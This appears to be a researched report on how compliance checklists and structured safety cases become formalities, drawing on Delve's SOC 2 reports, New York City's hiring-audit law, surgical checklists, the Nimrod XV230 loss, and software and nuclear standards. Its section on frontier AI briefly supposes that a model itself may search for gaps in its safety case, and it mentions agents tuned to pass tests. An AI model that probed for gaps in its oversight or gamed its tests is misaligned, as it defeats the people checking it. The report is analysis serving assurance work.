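In 1990, US officials suspected that federal computer security planning had become box-ticking. A 1987 law required federal agencies to write a security plan for every computer system that held sensitive information and to send the plans to outside reviewers. Gilbert (1990), in *1989 Computer Security and Privacy Plans (CSPP) Review Project*, described the review of 1,583 plans from 63 civilian agencies. In 97% of the plans, the agency stated that it assessed risks or planned to, but few plans showed any sign that an assessment had influenced the choice of safeguards. The reviewers couldn't tell whether agencies used the plans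 or whether the plans were "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement".

In the Defense Department's plans, some offices had approved personal computers for use without a network connection, although their equipment lists included modems. In several large submissions, every approval carried the same date, usually just before the plans went to the reviewers. FedRAMP quoted the 1990 warning in its early 2026 proposal and judged current security plans to be at best a minor improvement on a 1998 template.

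### How the paperwork replaces the safeguard

Suppose the shop's insurer requires staff to review 200 of the refund agent's decisions each month and sign a form to confirm it. The review can turn into paperwork in four steps:

1. The record is cheaper than the safeguard. At three minutes per decision, a proper review takes ten hours. Signing the form takes a minute.
2. The insurer sees only the form, which looks the same whether or not anyone did the review.
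3. The shop pays the assessor. If the insurer asks for an outside auditor, the shop hires one, and an auditor who insists on seeing the reviewed decisions may lose the next contract to one who accepts the form.
4. The shop gains from passing but not from learning. An employee who reports six wrong payments creates work and may raise the premium. An employee who never looked has nothing to report.

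At $40 an hour, skipping the reviews saves 10 × 12 × $40 = $4,800 a year. If the insurer rechecks one client in 50 each year and charges $20,000 when it finds a false form, the expected penalty is only 0.02 × $20,000 = $400. More generally, skipping a safeguard pays when:

cost of the safeguard > its benefit to the operator + chance of detection × penalty

If the reviews bring the shop no benefit, the insurer would have to recheck 24% of its clients or raise the penalty to $240,000 to make skipping them unprofitable. But if the reviews recover $6,000 a year in mistaken payments, the shop has a reason to do them even when nobody checks. If they mostly find honest customers whom the agent wrongly refused, the shop would have to pay for both the staff time and the refunds. Box-ticking is therefore most likely when a safeguard protects someone other than the organisation paying for it.

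Probably few managers do this calculation. More likely, staff review 50 decisions instead of 200 in a busy month, nobody outside notices, and 50 becomes normal.

Much of this account comes from Michael Power, an accounting scholar whose book *The Audit Society* (1997) describes the spread of auditing through British public life. Auditors often can't observe the quality of the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it, and organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. Power described two bad outcomes. In one, the audit records have little connection with the real work, as when someone signs a review form without doing the review. In the other, the audit changes the work, as when staff review only small, simple refunds because those are quickest to mark as correct.

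### The Delve affair

Delve is an American start-up that helps companies pass security audits. Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. Software companies show these reports to business customers, who often won't buy without one.

In March 2026, an anonymous employee of a Delve customer, writing as deepdelver (2026), published *Delve*, an investigation based partly on leaked reports. The employee alleged that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical and that Delve had written the auditors' conclusions before any independent testing. The employee also alleged that customers could accept ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, and that Delve gave each new customer a public web page listing security measures before the customer had done any work.

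Delve disputed much of this. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company replied on 20 March that most modern compliance platforms let clients adopt a fixed set of controls, so overlap between reports is to be expected. It called its templates "starting points only" and said customers were responsible for reviewing and finalising their own material.

That reply could explain why hundreds of reports list the same controls in the same words. Even identical test results are weak evidence of fraud, because auditors use stock phrases when they find no problems. The allegation about timing is more serious, because an auditor who signs a conclusion that someone else wrote before the tests has not reached one, and using a template doesn't excuse that.

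Customers had their own reasons not to look closely. deepdelver admits that the writer's company adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. The price had also dropped during negotiations from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test included, in which hired experts try to break into a system. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to those experts, they would have been paid only $30 an hour. A business customer who later read the SOC 2 report would not have known the price.

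The start-up investor Y Combinator asked Delve to leave its programme around 3 April, according to *The Delve Scandal* (2026), an article by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor. By then Delve had also been accused of reselling another start-up's software without credit, so Y Combinator's decision can't be read as a verdict on the audits. The decision also came from an investor, not a court or a professional body.

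#### What software could have caught

Checks of form and completeness would probably have found nothing wrong. A prefilled template has no empty fields, so it may do better on such checks than the work of an honest employee who leaves a question blank. Other automated checks could have helped with some of the alleged practices:

| Alleged practice | A check that could catch it | How it could still slip through |
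|---|---|---|
| Reports share almost all their text | Software compares reports from different companies | A language model rewords each report |
| Someone writes the conclusion before the tests | An outside service records when each file was created | The writer holds the conclusion back until after the tests |
| Some laptops lack disk encryption | A program reads the setting on every laptop | The company leaves laptops off its inventory |
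| A board meeting never took place | Software looks for the meeting in the directors' calendars | The directors enter a meeting and don't hold it |

Comparing reports would have been the easiest of these checks, but a buyer usually sees only one vendor's report. The leak made it possible to compare hundreds. An insurer or a professional body could make the same comparison routinely, although it would become much less useful once companies knew about it, just as a test does when developers tune an agent to pass it.

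Compliance evidence is harder to fake when a program reads settings directly from the live system. deepdelver claims that most of Delve's connections to customers' systems were only forms for uploading screenshots. If so, the software had little automatically collected data to check. A shop choosing a refund agent can ask the vendor which items in its compliance report a program read from the live system and which ones a person typed or uploaded.

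### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must also post the results online and notify applicants. Auditors calculate disparate impact ratios, and a ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, is a warning sign of discrimination.

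For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether their use is covered, and of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

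The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders can't tell whether the absence of a posted audit is lawful. The employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be withholding a bad result.

Employers have a strong reason to hide a bad result. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a company can comply with a ratio of 0.5, but publishing that number could help an applicant sue for discrimination. A lawsuit could cost more than the largest fine, which is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

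Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in the audit industry for *Auditing Work* and heard that many, if not most, tools on the market miss that threshold. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool. This evidence is consistent with employers publishing selectively, but doesn't prove that they do.

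Box-ticking usually produces a record with no safeguard behind it. In New York, however, some employers seem to have paid for a real test and then withheld the record, because the law made disclosing a bad result riskier than disclosing nothing.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two posted audits with the same ratio may therefore rest on very different work.

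#### The regulator's own checks

The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency in charge relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The agency examined 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

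Some of those 17 may be harmless, but the comptroller also found that the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The agency's reviews seem to have become routine paperwork too, and an employer with a defective audit had little to fear from them.

The agency agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. It has also gained a more aggressive commissioner, more staff and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools now. More staff could help the agency detect violations, but it would still need a way to find employers that wrongly decide the law doesn't apply to them.

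### Surgical checklists

Surgery provides better evidence on whether checklists work, because researchers can count deaths and complications. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The surgical team goes through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

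*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied eight hospitals around the world before and after they adopted a surgical safety checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications fell from 11% to 7%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) then studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, which had made hospitals report publicly on their use of checklists. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not a statistically significant change, and complications barely changed.

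One explanation is that many Ontario teams completed the form without having the conversation. The hospitals reported nearly universal use, but a nurse can tick "team members have introduced themselves" even if nobody has. In an editorial published with the study, the physician Lucian Leape argued that the checklist had probably failed because teams weren't really using it. The eight hospitals in the earlier study had local leaders who introduced the list and trained staff to use it.

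Leape's explanation is plausible, but it can become an excuse if people infer from poor results that the checklist was poorly used. To avoid this, someone has to watch operations and judge how teams use the checklist without knowing how the patients fared.

Other researchers put more weight on study design. The 2009 study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements may have caused part of the drop, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. Ontario's study also lacked a comparison group, but it covered most of a province instead of a few selected hospitals. Its patients also started at lower risk, which left less room for improvement.

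The Ontario study also did not show that the checklist had no effect. The odds of death after the checklist was introduced were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The data are compatible with a reduction of up to 20%, which would save many lives across a province, but not with a reduction close to the halving seen in 2009.

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, dealt with part of the design problem by introducing the checklist in random order to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but the drop was not significant across the two hospitals combined. The checklist probably helps when teams adopt it properly, but a hospital's report that it uses the checklist is poor evidence that its teams have done so.

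### Keeping the gains of a checklist

Checklists are still useful. They catch omissions by people who know what to do, such as a surgeon who forgets an antibiotic on a busy day. They apply the same questions to a large company and a small one, so the outcome depends less on which one argues better. They are also easy to enforce, because an inspector can see that an item is missing without being an expert in the system. Gilbert reports that even the federal security plans did some good, because writing them raised awareness of computer security and made it easier for security officers to promote it.

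A better design can keep these advantages and make box-ticking less attractive. The insurer could replace the signed form with a log that the review software creates while an employee reviews the 200 refund decisions. It could also plant five wrong decisions in each month's sample. If a careful reviewer catches each one with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, the chance of missing all five is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. An employee who approves everything unread will always miss all five. The insurer can still check the result in seconds.

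Equal treatment depends on clear rules about who is covered. New York has no central register of audits, and employers that haven't posted an audit don't have to explain why. The city could require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, with its reasons. Failing to file would then be a violation that a clerk could find, and inspectors could recheck a random sample of the statements. Paying auditors independently of the employers they audit would also help, as it probably did in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

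Rewarding learning is harder. The insurer could favor a shop that reports six wrong payments and fixes the cause over one that reports twelve perfect months. Lawmakers could similarly protect an employer from some legal claims if it publishes a low impact ratio and promptly corrects the problem. But that protection would limit the claims of applicants the tool had already harmed, so it might only bar the use of the published audit as evidence and leave applicants free to sue on other grounds.

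People will also hurry through a checklist if it has a hundred items. The reviewers in 1990 concluded that no model plan existed and that a good plan did not have to list every possible safeguard. The World Health Organization encourages hospitals to adapt its surgical checklist to local practice. Local changes can make the items more useful to the people who use them, but they also make hospitals harder to compare. For refund agents, an insurer could keep a short common list, with items such as a limit on total refunds per order, and let each shop add checks for its own hazards.

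## How do structured safety arguments fail?

A safety argument can become a formality, just as a checklist can. The best-known example is the safety case for the British military's fleet of Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. Engineers completed it in 2005. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

### The Nimrod safety case

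Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the UK government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had got into an enclosed bay low in the fuselage, where a hot-air duct ignited it. The fuel most likely overflowed from a valve further forward during refuelling, though a leaking coupling was also possible. If it overflowed, no part had failed, and the danger came from where the designers had put the valve and the duct. In that case, an inspector who checked each part against its specification would have found nothing wrong.

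A safety case is supposed to catch this kind of problem, and UK rules had required one for military aircraft since 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The project took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

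BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups overlapped, since hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air duct, was in both. So the warning was in the file, and it got lost in the following steps:

1. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. It deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.
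2. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.
3. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully either. It approved the work, took over the open hazards and rated H73 "tolerable".

BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is partly fair, since most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could study it properly. But the number of open hazards doesn't depend on what caused the fire.

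In Haddon-Cave's diagnosis, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They thought they were writing down something they already knew. The UK's Military Aviation Authority lists some of the resulting errors in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*:

- The authors relied on a system that would detect and put out a fire in the bay. The bay had no such system.
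- They wrote that crews used the hot-air duct only to start the engines. In fact, crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for air conditioning.
- They estimated one leak from a fuel coupling per million flying hours. The fleet had 30 such leaks in 1988 alone.

Any crew member could have corrected the second error, but the people who flew and maintained Nimrods took no part in preparing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, described similar problems across military safety cases. Consultants who might never have examined the equipment wrote very long documents, often to justify their invoices, and auditors tended to check the process instead of the content.

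He still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. His review had concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Nobody can test that conclusion, but it is plausible because much of the missing information was already in maintenance records or known to the crews.

### Does arguing for safety create bias?

The Nimrod's engineers started from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe and looked for evidence to support it. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, argued that safety cases encourage this, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias and overlook evidence that it isn't.

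Confirmation bias may also spread to the regulator. In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Rae summarised Leveson's view that a regulator who reads the applicant's argument adopts the applicant's way of thinking instead of acting as an adversary. Ladkin asked in reply why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another message in the debate, adds that some companies present the same material for the same equipment with and without a safety-case system, and that the writer saw no difference in how assessors approached it. The writer is experienced, but these are impressions, and it is hard to notice bias in colleagues you respect.

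Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* called this a "bold statement". The comparison doesn't show that safety cases cause accidents, because governments tend to require them where the work is already dangerous. Britain required them offshore in 1992, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people.

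One remedy for confirmation bias is to have someone search for defeaters. On the Nimrod, a challenger could have imagined a fire in the bay and asked where the fuel came from. People who worked with the fleet already knew that fuel could escape from the valve during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and re-enter through the joints. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would manage risks instead of assuming safety.

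Authors can also state in advance what would refute a claim. Suppose the Nimrod's engineers had agreed that two coupling leaks in a year would disprove their estimate of one leak per million flying hours. The maintenance records would have disproved it immediately, since there were 30 leaks in 1988. If the estimate applied to a whole aircraft, that many leaks would be expected only over about 30 million flying hours.

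Before launch, the shop could write down that if the refund agent sends two refunds to the wrong person in one day, sub-claim 1 is false and the agent will be switched off. A manager then can't decide in January, when returns pile up, that two a day was always acceptable.

Independent review is another common remedy, but it does little good if the reviewer doesn't read the reports. The Nimrod nominally had an independent reviewer, QinetiQ, which gave its approval without reading them. Reviewers also need the skill to criticise what they read. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, warned in 2008 that organisations recognise the need for people who can write safety cases but often overlook the need for people who can challenge them. A former railway inspector told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors had followed paper trails and seldom asked whether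 the safety case itself was adequate, a complaint Haddon-Cave repeats.

### Would fixed methods work better?

Civil engineers rarely have to persuade a regulator with an original argument. *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases* (Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a Canadian code for concrete buildings, which sets out how to calculate the load on a footing and requires certain concrete to reach a strength of at least 20 megapascals after 28 days. Two inspectors who measure that strength should get the same answer.

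Whoever writes a safety case chooses its evidence and line of reasoning. A regulator who has reviewed fifty safety cases may therefore have learned little that helps with the next one. Maibaum and colleagues doubted that regulators could cope with hundreds of one-off arguments. They also feared that safety cases would help software engineers avoid developing standard methods of design and analysis like those in older branches of engineering.

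Supporters of safety cases can answer with argument patterns, which are reusable outlines for recurring problems. An insurer could publish a pattern for refund agents with places for the per-order limit, the daily cap and the tests with hostile emails. Its reviewers would soon learn where such arguments tend to be weak. Maibaum and colleagues accepted that templates might help, but thought they probably wouldn't help enough.

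Engineers seem to share few patterns. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, found very little reported reuse, particularly between organisations, mainly because few people publish their experiences. Patterns can also bring back box-ticking. Kelly advised organisations to worry when every safety case in a field starts to look the same, because engineers may be forcing new problems into an old structure.

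Fixed rules depend on long experience, so they suit concrete better than a language model that reads hostile emails. Habli and colleagues describe the McDermid Square, a diagram from UK defence guidance. Under it, a safety case needs more argument, evidence and independent scrutiny as the problem and the solution become less familiar.

### Fallacies in safety arguments

A safety case can also rest on plausible but faulty reasoning. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) compiled a taxonomy of such fallacies, drawing on real safety arguments, to help writers and reviewers recognise them.

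The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" is a good example. Thirty years of flying was evidence about past use, but the aircraft were ageing, and the air force had been flying them harder since the late 1990s. The safety record also included the loss of at least three aircraft, though to other causes.

Kelly described how a safety argument can also mislead readers when it claims that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refers them to the hazard list for proof. A busy reader may take this to mean all hazards, including unidentified ones, and may never open the list to check how well each hazard on it was mitigated.

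The shop could make a similar mistake by concluding, from the absence of customer reports, that no refund has gone to the wrong person. Someone who receives another customer's money has little reason to report it.

Diagrams can make weak reasoning harder to see. Haddon-Cave came across GSN charts that were yards long and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". Kelly made the same point about colourful, hyperlinked charts, which can make authors and readers overconfident.

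Training in logic would help reviewers catch some of these failures, but they also need to know the system. The argument that a fire suppression system would control a fire in the Nimrod aircraft's bay was reasonable, but the bay had no such system. Reviewers could not have discovered that by studying the argument's logic alone.

### How much evidence is there that safety cases work?

Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, judged the evidence for the value of safety cases to be weak. The main study they found, a 2017 report for NASA, relied on published literature and interviews. Accounts of successful large projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Habli and colleagues added that most other safety activities also lack good evidence, since serious accidents are rare and researchers can't easily measure what prevented them.

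They also wrote that for two decades, researchers have produced new notations, software tools and formal logics without finding out enough about what working engineers need. For example, researchers often treat the manual work of writing a safety case as a weakness and try to automate it, but that work may be what makes engineers understand their system. If so, that is also a reason to be cautious about safety cases written by AI.

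Habli and colleagues outlined a study that would compare a safety case drawn in GSN, a detailed list of hazards, and the documents that the DO-178C guidelines require, all for the same piece of aircraft software. Researchers would then count the safety incidents caused by software over five years. The study would be expensive, and few managers would pay for the same assurance work twice, so Habli and colleagues expected observing real projects to be more practical.

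Surveys of practitioners are more encouraging but can't settle the question. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 45 people and interviewed the nine who agreed. Participants then rated the importance of each benefit from 1 to 5:

| Benefit | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Helps developers and assessors communicate | 3.86 |
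| Makes a team think about safety more rigorously | 3.86 |
| Covers new systems that have no rules yet | 3.71 |
| Is easy to engage with | 3.14 |

The reported averages are possible only if seven people answered. The interviewees came from personal contacts and safety conferences, so the sample probably missed people who had given up on the method. Even this group reported serious difficulties. Large safety cases were hard to navigate, and few people had the skills to write a convincing one. Some participants also worried that manufacturers could overlook or leave out inconvenient hazards.

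Seven of the nine recommended starting the safety case early and updating it often. Seven also wanted stronger analysis that involves more people, including outside reviewers. The advice is sensible, but the study didn't test whether following it makes systems safer. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) still describes practice as mixed, with many more examples of ineffective use than good use.

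The case for defeaters, independent review, argument patterns and refutation conditions therefore rests mostly on reasoning and on accidents where people had neglected them. Accidents are a biased sample, because a sloppy safety case for a sound aircraft can go unnoticed for decades when there is no crash to prompt a public inquiry.

### The dispute over frontier AI

AI developers and government researchers have published sketches of safety cases for frontier models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that these sketches borrow the method's name but leave out much of its substance:

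- Most sketches concentrate on the decision to release a finished model and give little attention to choices made during training, or to the years after release. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft isn't safe to fly merely because it didn't crash in tests. Engineers also made decisions throughout its development that reduced the danger.
- The analysis of hazards is often narrow. One influential paper considers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Training a model toward the wrong goal could cause either a small harm or a huge one, so it is unclear when such an author would count it as a hazard.
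- Some authors skip the reasoning between a claim and its evidence. In one sketch, the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack leads directly to evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence is enough.

These omissions matter because developers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power. A developer who leaves out those industries' methods can't cite their experience as support. That experience is also weaker support than it sounds, as Habli acknowledged in an earlier paper, published in 2021. By that paper's standards, Feakins and colleagues' worked example can explain their approach but can't show that it works.

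Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have deeper doubts. Ryan Greenblatt expects safety cases to have bad "epistemic effects" on the people who write them, because the task is to argue that a model is safe. He would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Leveson's objection is similar. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies only to bad ones. This answer isn't fully convincing, because the Nimrod's engineers were also expected under UK rules to find the aircraft's hazards, and they still wrote to support a predetermined conclusion, despite the country's decades of experience with safety cases.

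Bowen and colleagues, another group of AI researchers, object that safety cases require only one compelling argument from a developer, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues reply that the UK defence ministry requires people to manage safety until they retire the equipment. The rules do require this, but Haddon-Cave found that many safety cases sat untouched on a shelf.

People also disagree about whether safety cases suit adversarial risks. Engineers understand the thousands of parts in an aircraft, and hazards such as leaking fuel aren't deliberate. An AI system may have few parts, but nobody fully understands the model, and attackers or the model itself may search for gaps in the safety case. Feakins and colleagues accept that safety and security cases have historically been separate fields. Supporters of safety cases reply that if a developer can't make a convincing argument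 that a powerful model is safe, people should know that before its release.

A safety argument can remain valid against an adversary where it relies on fixed limits outside the model, such as the refund tool's cap on each order. Frontier developers have fewer such limits.

Some alignment researchers would replace safety cases with risk reports, in which developers describe the dangers they have found without having to argue that the total risk is acceptable. Haddon-Cave's proposal for risk cases was similar. The defence ministry reviewed and rejected it, according to Feakins and colleagues. A risk report might reduce the pressure to reach a favourable conclusion, but someone would still have to read it carefully. BAE's reports listed hazard H73 as open, and the people who approved them missed it.

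### Bad checklists and bad arguments

A bad checklist result takes little effort to produce, but it is also easy to compare with others. After someone leaked hundreds of Delve's audit reports, a reader could notice how similar they were without understanding any company's security. Safety cases differ from one another even when they are good, so a reviewer can't learn much by comparing two of them.

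Structured safety arguments also take more expertise to check than checklists. A clerk can spot a missing checklist item, but judging a 200-page argument that an agent resists hostile emails takes someone who knows how such attacks work. Without that person, a long and fluent argument may only make the buyer more confident than they should be.

Some errors in an argument are still easy to find. Those in the Nimrod safety case ranged from simple to difficult:

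| Error | What someone had to do to find it |
|---|---|
| Engineers had left 40% of the hazards open | Count the entries in the hazard list |
| The estimated leak rate was far too low | Compare it with the maintenance records |
| Crews used the hot-air duct in flight | Ask a crew member |
| The bay had no fire suppression system | Inspect the bay or its drawings |
| Fuel from the valve could reach the hot-air duct | Work out where the fuel would go after an overflow |

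A program could have found the first error and perhaps the second. The last error probably destroyed XV230, and finding it required an engineer who knew the aircraft and was trying to imagine how it could catch fire.

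## What did aviation, nuclear and car safety learn from using both?

Aviation, nuclear power and the car industry combine checklists with safety arguments in different proportions. Civil aviation relies mainly on a detailed standard for its software. British nuclear operators write a safety case and use compliance with standards as part of the evidence. Car makers follow a standard that requires a safety case.

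### One braking system, assured twice

Developers who follow DO-178C, the aviation software standard, first classify software by how much harm its failure could do. Software that could contribute to a catastrophe is Level A and has to meet 71 objectives. For 30 of them, someone other than the person who did the work has to check it. Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects, has 26 objectives, and Level E has none. The objectives cover plans, requirements, design, code, tests and records. At Level A, for example, testers have to show that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself.

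In *Assurance cases and prescriptive software safety certification*, Hawkins, Habli and colleagues (2013) worked through the assurance of an aircraft's wheel-brake software twice, once with a safety case and once under DO-178C. Much of the evidence could serve both. The evidence DO-178C requires could cover what the safety case needed to show about the software, so a developer who had followed the standard would not need to repeat the testing to write the argument.

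Anyone writing a safety case has to analyze how the software could contribute to a hazard, such as brakes that fail on landing. DO-178C doesn't require this analysis because it leaves hazards to the separate safety process for the whole aircraft.

Suppose a programmer makes the brake software ignore wheel-speed readings that change suddenly, because they are usually electrical noise. A wheel that locks on a wet runway also changes speed suddenly, so the software would ignore the skid. The code could still meet every requirement the programmer received. DO-178C partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to send any requirement they add during design back to the safety engineers. This only helps if the programmer records the filter as a requirement rather than treating it as a detail of the code.

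Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the two approaches complement each other, and that even when a standard prescribes the evidence, an argument is useful for explaining why that evidence supports safety. The study is limited support for a general rule because it covers one system and the comparison is qualitative. Several of the researchers also worked at the University of York, where GSN was developed, so they had reason to favor safety cases. The finding about hazard analysis is more reliable than the rest because anyone can check it against the text of DO-178C.

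### From good methods to a failure rate

Many industries outside aviation use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It sets targets called safety integrity levels, or SILs, for how rarely a safety function may fail. Some functions act only when something goes wrong, like an emergency shutdown, and others run all the time:

| Level | Chance of failure each time the function has to act | Dangerous failures per hour, if it runs continuously |
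|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers can estimate such rates for hardware, which fails through wear and corrosion, and they have industry databases to help. Software doesn't wear out. It fails because someone made a mistake in the specification or the design, and it will fail the same way whenever the same conditions arise. The standard therefore recommends development methods for software at each level, with more rigour at the higher ones. This invites a chain of reasoning:

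1. A hazard analysis shows that a shutdown function may fail at most once in 1,000 demands.
2. The function therefore needs SIL 3.
3. The standard recommends certain methods for SIL 3 software.
4. The developer uses those methods.
5. The software therefore fails at most once in 1,000 demands.

The last step doesn't follow. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, call it a "large inductive gap", because good methods don't necessarily produce a given failure rate. They quote the safety engineer Felix Redmill, who described the methods assigned to each level as value judgements about what would support a reasonable claim. Another engineer, John McDermid, looked for signs that software built with the methods for higher levels fails less often. He thought the evidence did not support this assumption, though he didn't consider his assessment conclusive. DO-178B, the predecessor of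 DO-178C, warned against treating its software levels as failure rates.

Testing can't show that software meets the strictest failure-rate targets. Habli and colleagues put the practical limit of statistical testing before release at about one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. The most critical aircraft software corresponds to a target of one in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,155 years, the test duration Butler and Finelli gave in a well-known 1991 paper. Even that would be too short for most purposes, because software with a true rate of exactly one failure per billion hours would still finish the test without a failure 37% of the time.

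The prescribed methods still have some value, since aviation's record with DO-178C and its predecessors, which Rushby described, would be hard to explain if they did nothing. Habli and colleagues also accept that a disciplined process gives people reason to trust its outputs, such as test results. They propose adding an argument about the product itself, which says what the software must do to control a hazard and why these results show that it does. The developer then claims a justified degree of confidence instead of a failure rate that nobody measured.

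### The two legs of British nuclear safety

The operator of a British nuclear plant has to write a safety case, and the regulator sets goals without prescribing one way to meet them. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expect the case for a computer-based safety system to have two "legs". According to ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide those inspectors use, the legs are:

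- Production excellence. The operator shows that the supplier built the system well, by following current standards, running a modern quality management system and testing every function.
- Independent confidence-building. A team independent of the supplier examines the finished system, the way the supplier built it and the supplier's tests.

The first leg is close to a checklist, though an operator can depart from a standard by justifying the departure and, where necessary, compensating for it. Much of the second leg's value comes from its difference from the first. ONR wants the independent team to use dissimilar methods wherever reasonably practicable, for example by analysing the program's code with a tool the supplier did not use. If both teams used the same tool, their evidence would be correlated, because a flaw in the tool could hide the same mistake from both.

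If one leg is strong, the operator can do less on the other, but both must be sound. Otherwise a supplier with excellent paperwork could skip the independent examination.

Under the guide, if the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the operator has to do more than correct them. Because the faults cast doubt on the production process, the operator also has to re-examine that process for similar errors elsewhere, then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. Software vendors tend to fix the reported bugs and close the tickets. If the refund agent's vendor only blocks the four hostile emails a tester found, it still won't know why its own testing missed them.

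#### Limits on what anyone may claim

ONR also limits the reliability an operator can claim for software. Without a robust justification, an operator should claim only that the system will work about 70% of the times it is needed. With a robust justification, the best figure an operator can currently claim for a single computer-based safety system is one failure in every 10,000 times it is needed.

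The operator would need about 46,000 tests without a failure to support that figure. This is the rule of three with 99% confidence instead of 95%. Setting (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.01 gives *n* ≈ 4.6 ÷ 0.0001 = 46,000. The tests also have to resemble the conditions in which the system will act.

The refund agent's operator was considering a claim of one failure in 10,000 for payments to the wrong person. A shop that puts this figure in a safety case is claiming as much reliability for a language model and its tools as British inspectors will normally accept for a reactor's protection software. That is a demanding claim, although the shop can accept weaker evidence for it because the stakes are far lower.

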